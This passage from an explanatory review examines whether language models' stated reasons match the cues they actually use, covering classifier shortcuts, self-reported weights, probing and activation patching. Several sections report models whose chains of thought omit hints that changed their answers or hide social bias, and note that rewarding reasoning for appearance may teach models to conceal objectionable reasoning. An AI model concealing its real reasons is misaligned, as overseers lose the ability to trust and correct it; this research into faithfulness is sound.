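|---|---|---|---|
| Introversion or extraversion | 74 | 60 | 73 |
| Intuition or sensing | 74 | 57 | 75 |
| Feeling or thinking | 82 | 74 | 81 |
| Judging or perceiving | 74 | 60 | 73 |

Removing random words made almost no difference, whereas removing the type codes eliminated more than half of the advantage over guessing on three of the four dimensions. Much of this loss would not show up in accuracy, the share of correct answers. For intuition or sensing, accuracy fell only from 89 to 86 per cent, because most members are on the same side and a classifier can be right most of the time by always choosing that side.

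Saeteros and colleagues trained a new classifier on each version of the posts. Their results therefore show how well a classifier can do without the codes, which isn't quite the same as how much the original classifier relied on them. The replacement also left clues in the text. The placeholder became one of the strongest signs of extraversion, since it still showed where members had discussed types, and codes from another personality system remained. Without these clues, the classifiers might have done even worse.

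The essays contained no such giveaways. Some of the influential words made sense, such as "sorority" for extraversion and "homework" for conscientiousness, but others did not, such as "right", "class" and "hate", which were among the words that contributed most to agreeableness. *AI's personality-reading powers aren't always what they seem, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) reports that "hate" puzzled the researchers until they found it in sentences like "I hate it when my parents have to put up money for me", which expresses consideration. They take this as evidence that the classifier understands context.

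That may be right, but the evidence is weak. Saeteros and colleagues looked only at texts the classifier had judged correctly, chose those with the highest scores, and looked for a connection with the trait. That method can produce a plausible story for many words. The agreeableness classifier was right only 59 per cent of the time, so some of its correct answers were probably luck. A better test would be to change "hate" in such sentences and see whether the classifier changed its answer. The researchers told Dolan they want to develop more objective ways to evaluate these explanations.

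### Unnatural texts and the cost of testing

Even that test requires a decision about what to put in place of "hate". Deleting the word leaves "I it when my parents have to put up money for me", and a model may react to the broken sentence. Replacing it with "love" reverses the meaning, while "dislike" only weakens it. Each replacement could give a different result, so a word has influence only in comparison with a particular alternative. The same is true of larger cues. Someone who removes the posts about parties must either submit a shorter text, which might by itself lower the extraversion rating, or write other posts to fill the gap.

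Saeteros and colleagues avoided the problem of broken text by training a new classifier on each edited version. But nobody can retrain GPT-4 for every edit. A practical alternative is a control edit that disrupts the text just as much but should not affect the judgement, such as the random words here or the irrelevant material that Zhang and colleagues added to their prompts.

The cost depends mostly on whether researchers test one cue or every part of a text. Reber and colleagues paid roughly $60 to have 25,000 film reviews rewritten twice. Removing all exclamation marks from the updates that Peters and Matz used, and rating all 1,000 users again, would take 60,000 requests. Deleting each of a user's 200 updates in turn, and rating the affected batch each time, would take 1.2 million requests with the same two models and three rounds. That would measure the influence of each update but not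 identify what in the update was responsible.

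## Whether the reasons a model gives match the cues it follows

Asking GPT-4 why it rated someone 4 for extraversion takes a single request. If its explanations were reliable, few people would delete updates one at a time to see how the rating changes.

### Plausible reasons and faithful reasons

Suppose the model cites the user's posts about parties to explain its rating of 4. This explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful if it identifies what produced the rating. Now suppose that deleting those posts leaves the rating at 4, with nothing else in the text taking their place, and that deleting the exclamation marks lowers it to 3. The explanation is then plausible but unfaithful. An explanation that cited the exclamation marks would be faithful, though many readers would find it odd.

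Language models learn from many explanations that people found acceptable, so they can easily write plausible ones. Given the same updates and the rating of 4, a second model that did not produce the rating could write the same sentence about parties. Finding the sentence convincing therefore tells a reader very little about whether it is faithful.

A reason written after the rating can still be correct, just as a person can correctly recall why she did something. Unlike a later reason, reasoning written before the answer, called a chain of thought, can affect the rating, but it may not include all the causes. For example, exclamation marks might lead the model to write "she seems lively", and that phrase might then raise the rating. The chain of thought would be part of the cause but would omit the exclamation marks. It might also contain steps that made no difference to the answer.

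### How well people know their own weights

Psychologists have long studied whether the reasons people give match the cues they follow. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes human judges' insight into their own cue weights as "real but partial", citing a 1971 review by Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein and *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (Reilly and Doherty, 1992).

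The classic test starts with policy capturing, which estimates a judge's weights from many of her judgements. The researcher then asks the judge how heavily she weighted each cue, and correlates these stated weights with the estimated ones. Suppose someone has chosen between many pairs of flats, and her weights, on a scale from −100 to 100, come out like this:

| Attribute | Estimated weight | Stated weight |
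|---|---|---|
| Size | 60 | 50 |
| Quiet | 40 | 30 |
| Walkable neighbourhood | 10 | 30 |
| Natural light | −20 | 10 |
| High ceilings | −50 | −20 |

The two columns correlate at .96, even though she believes she likes natural light and in fact avoids it. A high correlation means the stated weights are right overall, but any one of them may still be wrong.

In *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) point out that the early studies often required more than 100 judgements from each person, which may have tired people and pushed them into simpler strategies than they would normally use. They also warn against averaging over people before comparing the weights, because individual errors then cancel out and the group looks more insightful than its members are.

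Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, raise a different objection to the studies of the 1970s and 1980s. Those studies assumed that everyone adds up weighted attributes, but many people use shortcuts, such as looking only at the most important attribute. In experiments by Morris and colleagues, people made 100 choices between two homes or two films, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. When the researchers fitted several possible strategies to each person's choices, weighted addition was the best fit for only 40 per cent of people.

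With this method, stated and estimated weights correlated at .80 and .86 on average in two studies of homes, and at .57 in a study of films. About half the people in the studies of homes had used a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without them, the averages were still .75 and .82. People knew less about how they had combined the attributes. The association between the shortcuts they reported and the ones inferred from their choices was only about .22 to .27.

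People in these experiments could have worked out their weights by remembering their choices. Morris and colleagues therefore showed each person's choices to a stranger and paid the stranger for accurate estimates of the weights. The strangers did worse than the people who had made the choices, which suggests that self-knowledge involves more than observing one's own behaviour.

### When stated and estimated weights disagree

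A low correlation does not prove that a judge lacks insight. *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* (Rakow, 2014) describes the test as two attempts to recover a policy, one from the judgements and one from the judge's description, and either can go wrong. If the estimated weights have a reliability of .80, even a judge who knew her weights perfectly would reach a correlation of only about .89, the square root of .80.

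People's descriptions of how they decide can be unreliable too. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policy from a set that included their colleagues' policies. They were no better at recognising the policy they had stated than the one the researchers had fitted to their decisions.

The judge and the analyst may also be describing different things. Chen and colleagues analysed data from 1,396 people who said how much they valued qualities such as factuality in an AI assistant's answers and then rated thousands of answers. People who cared more about a quality gave higher ratings to answers from models that other users considered strong on it, but not to answers that scored well on a text measure designed to capture it. More concrete statements were more informative, since people who had asked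 for shorter answers in their written feedback did give length less weight in their ratings.

The same mismatch is likely when a model explains a personality rating. If the model gives sociability as a reason and the analyst has counted the word "party", the two could be weakly related because the explanation is poor or because the count is a poor measure of sociability. The problem is smaller when the researcher supplies a fixed list of attributes and asks only about those, as the following studies do.

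### Hidden preferences in GPT-4o

A language model can correctly report how much weight it gives each cue without any self-knowledge. If it prefers large flats and says so, it may only be repeating what most people prefer. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by giving two models preferences that nobody could guess.

They invented 100 decision-makers, named after characters such as Macbeth and Thor, each of whom chose between options of one kind. Macbeth chose between flats and Thor between refrigerators. The options always differed on five attributes, and for each decision-maker a computer drew five random weights between −100 and 100. Macbeth was therefore as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The preferred option was the one with the higher value of

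*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *w*₄*x*₄ + *w*₅*x*₅

where the *x*s are the option's attributes on a common scale and the *w*s are the weights.

Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both now old models, on 50 choices by each decision-maker. The training examples contained the options and the choices but not the weights. The models then made 50 new choices on behalf of each decision-maker, and a regression estimated the weights behind those choices. The estimated weights correlated with the decision-makers' random weights at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had mostly worked.

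In separate conversations, the researchers gave each model ten more pairs of options per decision-maker. They asked it to report how heavily it was weighting each attribute, without stating a choice, and averaged the ten reports. The table shows how these averages correlated with the weights estimated from the models' choices.

| Model that gave the reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | .10 | −.01 |
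| After training on choices | .54 | .50 |
| After further training on correct reports | .74 | .75 |

The first row controls for guessing. The untrained models had the same general knowledge but had never seen Macbeth's choices, and their reports were almost useless. The models also could not have inferred the weights from their earlier answers, because no conversation contained both choices and reports.

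If the weights followed a normal distribution, a correlation of .54 would mean that someone who used the reports to judge which of two attributes mattered more would be right only about 68 per cent of the time. At .75, the figure would be about 77 per cent. The true correlations are probably somewhat higher, because Plunkett and colleagues estimated five weights from only 50 choices, and noise in those estimates lowers the measured correlation. If the estimates had a reliability of .80, correcting for this would raise the .54 to .60.

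The researchers trained the models further on the correct weights of half the decision-makers and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The models could not have memorised the answers, so they had learned something more general about reporting weights. They may have partly learned how to answer the question, such as how much of the scale to use.

The training also made the models better at reporting preferences that the researchers had not instilled. The researchers asked the models to make choices on behalf of 100 new characters, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer, and compared the weights the models reported with the weights behind their choices. Training on reports raised the correlation from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the results for random preferences, because common ideas about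 characters like Valjean could shape both the choices and the reports.

Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. Training a model to make Macbeth's choices may have taught it both to choose quiet flats and to describe Macbeth as someone who values quiet. The description would then be accurate without the model examining whatever produces its choices. This makes no practical difference for the preferences in the experiment, but it matters for other judgements, because later training might change a model's choices without changing its descriptions.

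### Naming the attribute that decided a choice

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, studied preferences that models already had. They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without reasoning before the answer. The models chose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software, each described by four attributes rated low, medium or high. Every choice involved a trade-off. The model gave its choice and then named the single most important attribute, in a form like "A. Safety."

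Freedman and Toni fitted a regression to each model's choices on 400 problems and used it to predict the choices on 100 others. They also used it to work out which attribute had decided each choice. Suppose the regression gives these weights for drugs, and count each step between levels as 1:

| Attribute | Weight | Advantage of drug A | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 1.0 | −1 | −1.0 |
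| Safety | 0.6 | +2 | +1.2 |
| Durability | 0.4 | +1 | +0.4 |
| Adherence | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 0.6, so the regression predicts that the model will choose drug A. Safety contributes most to this choice, and Freedman and Toni call it the driver. Efficacy has the largest weight, but here it counts against the chosen drug. A model could therefore report its general weights correctly and still name the wrong driver for a particular choice.

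The regressions predicted 80.4 per cent of the choices on new problems. Adding up the advantages with equal weights predicted 69.2 per cent, so the models weighted the attributes unequally. But the attribute the model named matched the driver in only 61.0 per cent of cases.

Some of these mismatches come from errors in the regression. It predicted the wrong choice in about a fifth of cases, and its driver then supported the option that the model had rejected. In those cases, a model that named a real advantage of its chosen option could not match the driver. If all the matches came from correctly predicted choices, the match rate among those choices would be 61.0/80.4, or 76 per cent.

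Even a match rate of 76 per cent could be largely due to chance, because the chosen option often had only one advantage to name. If the three levels were equally common, a program that picked one of the chosen option's advantages at random would match the driver 59 per cent of the time when the model always chose the option with more advantages, and 77 per cent when the number of advantages had no effect on the choice. The real models were between these two cases, so their stated reasons may have contained little information beyond which attributes favoured the chosen option.

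However, the models rarely named irrelevant attributes. In two versions of the drugs task, Freedman and Toni replaced durability with either the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border, and the models named these in only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of cases. The models also named the driver, defined here by the model's actual choice, more often when one attribute clearly dominated. The named attribute differed from the driver 11 per cent of the time in the quarter of cases where the leading attribute was furthest ahead, compared with 42 per cent in the quarter where the lead was smallest.

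Their results also allow a comparison between reasons given with and without a chain of thought. The table averages the results over drugs, policies and software.

| Model | Choices predicted (%): no reasoning | With reasoning | Driver named (%): no reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5 | 85.5 | 69.5 | 78.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.6 | 80.2 | 47.8 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.4 | 81.5 | 60.3 | 69.0 |
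| Ministral-3-14B | 77.1 | 65.3 | 56.3 | 43.6 |

For three of the models, reasoning first made the named attribute match the driver more often, although the regression predicted the choices slightly less well. Perhaps the reasoning focused on one attribute, which then influenced both the choice and the attribute named. Ministral's named attribute matched the driver less often with reasoning, but its two columns come from separately trained versions of the model. The regression also predicted the reasoning version's choices much less accurately, so it identified the driver less reliably.

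In a further test, Freedman and Toni started a new conversation and asked the models to score how decisive each difference between the options was, without asking them to choose. The highest-scoring attribute matched the driver 61.3 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as the reason the models gave with their choice. So the models were no better at identifying the driver when they had just made the choice.

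### Foreign workers in credit decisions

There is less evidence outside invented problems. Weller and Barkett's credit study compared models with a bank, and also had the models label how important each cue was for each applicant. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled being a foreign worker as highly important in 56.8 per cent of cases. Weller and Barkett contrast this with the weights estimated from the models' decisions. By those weights, the models on average relied less on protected attributes than the bank did.

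For Claude, the contrast depends on the prompt. Weller and Barkett express each weight as a share of the whole policy. With no guidance, Claude's weight for foreign-worker status was .15, slightly above the bank's .13. After the researchers told it which cues the bank had treated as strong or weak, that weight fell to .03. The same guidance brought the models closer to the bank on ordinary cues. For example, their average weight for the applicant's checking account rose from .18 to .35. The models seem to have adopted the acceptable part of the bank's policy but not the rest, though Weller and Barkett cannot tell whether this reflects training against discrimination or a general difficulty in following such a policy.

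At least after the guidance, Claude's labels suggest more reliance on a protected attribute than its decisions show, whereas people usually worry that a model will conceal such reliance. One possible reason is that a label describes one case, while a regression weight describes differences between cases. If nearly all applicants were foreign workers, a model could treat that status as important every time, yet it would explain very little about why one applicant got a better classification than another. A single percentage for one model cannot settle the matter, and Weller and Barkett leave a systematic comparison of stated and estimated weights to future work.

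### Whether the three studies conflict

A correlation of .54 and a match of 61 per cent are not far apart, although Plunkett and colleagues emphasise that models can report their weights and the other two studies emphasise the gap. Reports that identify the more important of two attributes about 68 per cent of the time would identify the most important of four less often.

The studies also differed in what they asked models to report. Plunkett and colleagues asked for all five weights and averaged ten reports, which removes some random error. Freedman and Toni asked for the one attribute that decided a particular choice, and counted the answer as wrong even if the model named a close second. The credit study used labels for individual applicants. A model could do well on the first test and badly on the others, just as a doctor may know that she generally gives the most weight to blood pressure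 but misremember what decided her last case.

The origin of the preferences may also matter. Plunkett and colleagues had just trained their models on thousands of consistent choices, which may have made the preferences unusually easy to report. The .46 and .40 they found for ordinary preferences, before any training on reports, are probably a better guide to how well an untrained model can report its own preferences. Measuring how much the method matters would require asking the same model both questions about the same choices.

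### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

In all these studies, the researcher asks about a cue by name. But an employer who reads a model's reasoning about an applicant needs to know whether the model mentions an influential cue without being asked. Plunkett and colleagues make this distinction, since a model may be able to report a cue and still leave it out.

To test whether a model's chain of thought omits a cue it followed, researchers ask the same multiple-choice question twice, first without a hint and then with one, such as "a professor thinks the answer is C". If the answer changes to C, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

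Some answers would have changed even without the hint. Suppose the model changes its answer to C on 200 of 1,000 questions after a hint is added, and 60 of those 200 chains of thought mention the hint, a rate of 30 per cent. If asking again without a hint produces 20 changes to C by chance, the hint accounts for only about 180 of the 200, and the rate is closer to 33 per cent. The correction is small here, but it is larger when a hint has little effect.

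Turpin, Michael and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A for the new question, and justified this choice with arguments about the question's content, without mentioning the pattern.

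Those models wrote out their reasoning only because the prompt told them to. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which produce a long chain of thought before every answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, tested whether this text is more complete and found that such models still often used a hint without mentioning it.

These tests provide good evidence of omission, because the researcher knows that the hint changed the answer. They provide weaker evidence about ordinary cues. A model might leave out a professor's opinion because it looks like a poor basis for an answer, but it has no obvious reason to leave out posts about parties. Mentioning a hint also does not prove that it influenced the answer, since a chain of thought can discuss a hint and reject it, or repeat it without any effect on the answer.

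Plunkett and colleagues note that many researchers consider it unsafe to train models to write better chains of thought. If developers reward reasoning for how it looks, the model may learn to hide whatever they would object to. Plunkett and colleagues suggest training models to report their weights accurately instead, in the hope that the chain of thought improves as a side effect. Their experiments did not test this, because GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are not reasoning models.

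### Removing the cue that the model names

A more general test changes each cue that an explanation names and checks whether the named cues have more influence than the others. *Walk the Talk?*, published in 2025 by Matton and colleagues, applies this idea to whole concepts in a question, such as a person's sex or a patient's symptom. A second language model rewrote the question to change one concept at a time, and the researchers compared the effect of each change with the influence that the explanations implied the concept had. They found that some explanations hid the influence of social bias and others misrepresented which medical evidence had affected the answer.

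Freedman and Toni ran a simpler version of this test on their own data. They took 314 cases in which the model named an attribute other than the driver, and removed each of the two from the description in turn. In another version, they set the attribute to medium for both options instead of removing it. The table shows how often the model's choice changed.

| Change to the description | The driver (%) | The attribute the model named (%) |
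|---|---|---|
| Attribute removed | 59.2 | 36.0 |
| Attribute set to medium for both options | 59.6 | 30.6 |

When the regression and the stated reason disagreed, the regression was usually the better predictor of what would change the choice. This is stronger evidence than the 61 per cent match, because it measures influence without assuming that the regression had correctly identified what drove the choice.

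The named attributes may have had even less influence than the table suggests, since some choices would have changed without any edit. When Freedman and Toni repeated a problem with the options and attributes in different orders, two answers differed about 27 per cent of the time. This is not far below the 30.6 and 36.0 per cent for the attributes that the models named, though the comparison is rough because the 27 per cent comes from a broader set of problems and models.

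## Cues a model represents but does not use

A doctor may miss a diagnosis because she did not notice a symptom, or because she noticed it and gave it no weight. Policy capturing cannot distinguish these cases, since the symptom is unrelated to her diagnoses in both. If a language model's weights are public, a researcher can look for the cue in the internal states that the model computes from the text before it answers.

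This splits the judge's side of the lens model into two steps. Encoding carries a cue from the text into the internal states, and readout turns those states into an answer. If the cue affects the answer only through one internal quantity, and both relations are linear, then

utilisation = correlation of cue with internal quantity × correlation of internal quantity with answer

A utilisation of .09 could mean that the model encodes a cue well but makes little use of it (.90 × .10), or that it barely encodes the cue but relies heavily on what it does encode (.10 × .90). Zhang and colleagues found something like the first case without examining internal states, in models that could name the more reliable source but did not use its track record. Internal states can show which cues are present while the model is judging.

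### Probes and erasure

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from a model's internal states. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents that a Facebook update is about a party. She labels several hundred updates, runs them through the model, and records the internal state at one layer and one token, perhaps 4,000 numbers. The probe calculates

score = *a* + *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + …

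where the *h*s are those numbers, and training chooses the *w*s so that updates about parties score high. Because it combines all the numbers, a probe can find a cue that superposition has spread over many units. As with a regression on many cues, only its accuracy on new updates counts.

A probe's high accuracy on new updates shows that the information is present, but, as with embeddings, it does not show that the model uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) describes this as a key drawback of probes, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) notes that early work largely assumed that models use the information probes find.

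To test use, a researcher has to change the internal states. *Amnesic Probing* proposes erasing the information and seeing whether the model's output changes. In the simplest case, the probe finds a single direction *v*, of length 1, and the researcher subtracts the part of the state that lies along it:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

Here *h* · *v* is the sum of the products of matching numbers in *h* and *v*. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out the full test of whether a model uses information. The information must be present, and performance must drop when the researcher removes it. This drop must be larger than the drop from removing the same amount of random information, and performance must recover when the researcher restores the original information. With this test, *Amnesic Probing* found that models do not necessarily use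 information that a probe detects well.

Erasure can mislead because it may also remove a related cue, or leave enough of the target cue for the model to use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that such imperfections undermine causal conclusions. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) found that a classifier may still perform well after researchers erase the label it has to predict, so an unchanged answer does not prove that a model ignored the information.

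### Steering, patching and stitching

Other interventions alter or exchange internal states instead of erasing part of them. In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the state:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

The direction is often the average state for updates about parties minus the average state for other updates. If pushing the state in this direction raises the extraversion rating, the later layers respond to that direction.

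Activation patching copies internal states from one run of a model into another, at a chosen layer and chosen tokens. If states copied from an update about a party raise the rating of an update about homework, those states carry something that affects the rating. Model stitching joins the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of another. Without an adapter, this works only if the two models are closely related, for example the same model before and after post-training.

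| Method | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Probe | The information is present in the internal states |
| Erasure | The answer depends on what the researcher removed |
| Steering | The answer responds to a direction in the internal states |
| Activation patching | The copied states carry a difference that affects the answer |
| Model stitching | The weights of certain layers are enough to carry a difference between two models |

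All but the first are causal tests, but they test states that the researcher has produced. Strongly shifting the model's internal state along a direction can create a state that no real text would, or change the answer through a computation the model does not normally use. Researchers therefore compare the effect with that of shifts in random directions. Patching also copies all the information that the chosen tokens have gathered in earlier layers, so it locates a difference without identifying the computation that produced it.

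### Judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text

In *Represented but misread*, a November 2026 preprint, Jochen Laubrock of the University of Potsdam applied these methods to a judgement with a known criterion. He tested six open-weight base models, which have only learned to predict text, and their post-trained versions, all with 4 to 12 billion weights. The models judged whether a person or an AI had written each of 300 German chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. The AI texts covered the same material as the human ones. For the chats, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote messages on topics students had written about, and Laubrock cut every message to 25 words.

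The prompt asked for one word, "Mensch" (human) or "KI" (AI). Laubrock compared the probabilities of the two words:

score = log P(KI) − log P(Mensch)

He analysed these scores with signal detection theory, which separates two things that accuracy mixes together. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is how well a judge tells two kinds of text apart. The response criterion, *c*, is how much evidence the judge requires before answering "AI", and has nothing to do with the lens model's criterion. If hits are the share of AI texts that the judge calls AI, and false alarms the share of human texts that it calls AI, then

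*d*′ = *z*(hits) − *z*(false alarms)

*c* = −½ [*z*(hits) + *z*(false alarms)]

where *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A judge with 69 per cent hits and 31 per cent false alarms has a *d*′ of 1 and a *c* of 0. One with 16 and 2 per cent also has a *d*′ of about 1, but its *c* is about 1.5. It misses most of the AI texts because it demands more evidence, although it distinguishes the two kinds equally well.

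The models often gave the same answer to nearly every text, so Laubrock calculated *d*′ from the scores instead. Take every pair of one AI text and one human text, and let AUC be the share of pairs in which the AI text has the higher score. Then

*d*′ = √2 × *z*(AUC)

A *d*′ of 1 means the AI text scores higher than the human text in 76 per cent of pairs, 0 means 50 per cent, and −1 means 24 per cent. A general bias towards "Mensch" lowers every score but leaves the order unchanged, so it cannot make *d*′ negative. A negative value means the model generally scored the human texts as more AI-like than the AI texts.

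Probes two thirds of the way through the network separated the classes well, with a median *d*′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper and 3.70 for the textbooks. The answers separated them far less well, and the table shows their *d*′ before and after post-training, with the same prompt.

| Model | Chats | Newspaper | Textbooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −.21 → −.72 | .48 → −.34 | .01 → −.49 |
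| Gemma 3 12B | −.36 → −.81 | −.02 → .07 | 1.64 → .68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −.68 → −.80 | −.36 → −1.01 | .55 → −.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −.07 → .28 | −.14 → −.45 | −.12 → −.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −.23 → −.70 | .07 → −.07 | .43 → −.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −.05 → −.05 | .60 → .04 | .01 → .39 |

Post-training lowered *d*′ by .34 on average, with a 95 per cent interval from .11 to .56. For a judge at chance, a fall of that size would reduce the share of correctly ordered pairs from 50 to about 41 per cent. Average *d*′ fell for all six models, though only slightly for the two OLMo models. The average fall was .29 across three wordings of the prompt, but only 8 of the 18 individual comparisons showed a fall with every wording. The average is therefore a poor guide to the effect on any one model and type of text.

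The cues the models represented were also fairly ordinary. A classifier based on word frequencies reached 1.73 on the chats, better than the typical probe. A probe on the average token embedding, before the first layer, reached 1.48. So when answering, the models failed to use differences in vocabulary and style that a much simpler program could find.

A probe also has an advantage over the model because it is trained on labels that reflect which cues matter in that collection. The model has to rely on what it already associates with AI writing. When Laubrock applied probes trained on the newspaper segments to the chats, the Gemma 3 probes typically ranked the messages in the wrong order (median −.46), so the model had no single sign of AI authorship on which to base its answers. Putting 16 labelled examples in the prompt reliably improved the answers in 8 of 11 tests on the chats. Even with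 these examples, post-trained models did worse than their base models in all five comparisons, so missing information about the labels does not explain the effect of post-training.

### The cues behind the authorship answers

Laubrock also ran a lens model analysis of the chats with 34 measured cues, such as word length and the share of adjectives. For most post-trained models, matching (*G*) was between −.49 and −.61, meaning they weighted the cues largely in reverse. They treated long words, nouns, adjectives and low readability as signs of AI. In these messages, however, the AI used more verbs and adverbs and a more varied vocabulary, while the students used more long words and adjectives. In Gemma 3 12B, the correlation between average word length and the AI score rose from −.04 to .24 with post-training.

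Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated stereotype from descriptions of earlier, more formal chatbots. The evidence for this is indirect. Qwen3 already weighted the cues in reverse before post-training, and OLMo 2 weighted them in the right direction after post-training (*G* = .37). The cues are also correlated, so some may be proxies.

A cue's influence is easier to establish when the cue is a sentence in the prompt stating the share of AI texts. Changing the stated share from 20 to 80 per cent changes the odds from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16, so an ideal judge would raise every score by ln 16, or 2.77. The base models raised their scores by only .18 to 1.40 on average, while five of the six post-trained models raised theirs by 3.67 to 10.93. Part of this difference arose because post-trained models gave more extreme scores in general. The change in stated share mostly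 affected the response criterion, as signal detection theory predicts, and moved *d*′ by .14 on average in no consistent direction.

### Where post-training changed the answers

For Apertus and OLMo 2, the developers released versions from each stage of post-training. On the textbook summaries, the fall in *d*′ happened during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Laubrock built hybrids by combining layers from before and after that stage. Apertus, which has 32 layers, had a *d*′ of .43 before fine-tuning and −.04 after it. With the first 8 layers from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned one, *d*′ was .59, and with the reverse arrangement it was −.50. Fine-tuned early layers were therefore enough to produce the fall, even though the answer emerges at the end of the network. But both hybrids scored outside the range of the original models,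 so combining layers had effects of its own.

Activation patching showed where in the prompt the change was. At layer 16, Laubrock swapped states at either the summary tokens or the tokens after them, which contained the question and the cue for an answer.

| Apertus model that received the states | Unchanged | Summary tokens exchanged | Later tokens exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | .43 | .43 | −.42 |
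| Fine-tuned | −.04 | −.11 | .41 |

By the middle of the network, the difference was in the states of the question and answer cue, which draw on the text through attention. At lower layers, the summary tokens also carried part of the difference in Apertus, but not in OLMo 2. So fine-tuning mainly changed the readout of the text, though in Apertus it seems to have changed the encoding too.

### The opposite result for negated statements

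Post-training had the opposite effect on judgements about the truth of negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Laubrock used 748 matched pairs of true and false statements, for which the highest possible *d*′ was 4.54.

| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers, post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | .80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −.88 | 4.54 |
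| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | .06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

The Gemma base models gave "True" and "False" little probability, so their figures are less reliable. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, a probe trained to detect truth in simple statements ranked false negated statements above true ones. It seems to have tracked whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the "not". The base models' answers may have followed the same pattern, but Laubrock did not test this statement by statement.

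Patching gave different results for the two models. In Apertus, copying the fine-tuned model's states at the tokens after the statement into the base model produced 96 per cent of the improvement by layer 10. In OLMo 2, copying the states of the statement itself produced 82 per cent of it at layer 12, although all higher layers were the base model's. Fine-tuning had therefore changed how OLMo 2 encoded the statement, and the base model's upper layers could already use the new encoding. A perfect probe score before fine-tuning doesn't rule out such a change.

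The training data may explain why the two judgements moved in opposite directions. Laubrock searched OLMo 2's 939,344 fine-tuning conversations and found 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. To test this explanation, he fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 of these conversations, alone or with about 2,000 labelled authorship judgements of German news articles. The labels were correct, random, or based on a stereotype that formal texts come from an AI. The table shows the *d*′ of the answers, averaged over three training runs.

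| Test texts | Conversations only | Correct labels | Formality labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New articles like those in training | −.30 | 4.28 | .11 | .13 |
| Newspaper segments | −.06 | 2.18 | −.35 | −.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −.12 | 1.39 | .32 | .03 |
| Chats | .04 | −.58 | −.29 | −.21 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the model's answers on newspaper and textbook texts, but made them worse than chance on the chats. The model still held the relevant information, since a probe on the chats reached 1.32, compared with 1.42 before training. Laubrock suggests that the answers now followed the differences between AI and human news, which are misleading on chats. To test this, he applied a news probe from the original base model to each message. The probe's scores correlated at .68 with the answers after training on correct labels, and at .04 after training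 on random ones. A news classifier based on word frequencies correlated at only .32 with the answers after training on correct labels, so this training seems to have connected the answers to something the base model already represented.

This shows that a small amount of training can determine how a model uses the cues it represents. It does not explain the original fall in *d*′, because training on the conversations alone did not reproduce that fall. That training used only 2 per cent of the official fine-tuning data and a lighter method.

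The study is a preprint by a single author. Nobody else can repeat the authorship tests on the same texts, because the newspaper articles are confidential, the summaries are under copyright, and the students have not yet been asked to consent to publication. The newspaper segments also come from only 14 articles. The results for negated statements are easier to check because the statements and code are public.

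### Length and prestige inside models that grade answers

Independent work on models that grade other models' answers has found a similar gap, with a clearer limit on when it occurs. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 open-weight models on pairs of answers in which the better-looking answer is worse. The models' verdicts, averaged over both orders of the answers, agreed with human labels 45.6 per cent of the time. Probes on their internal states reached 84.6 per cent.

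Much of the probes' success came from length, since always choosing the shorter answer would have been right 79.9 per cent of the time. After Mukherjee and Sitaram statistically removed length and eight other surface features from the internal states, the probes still reached 68.6 per cent, compared with 50.7 per cent for probes trained on shuffled labels. So the models represented something else relevant to quality, though less than the probes' original accuracy suggests.

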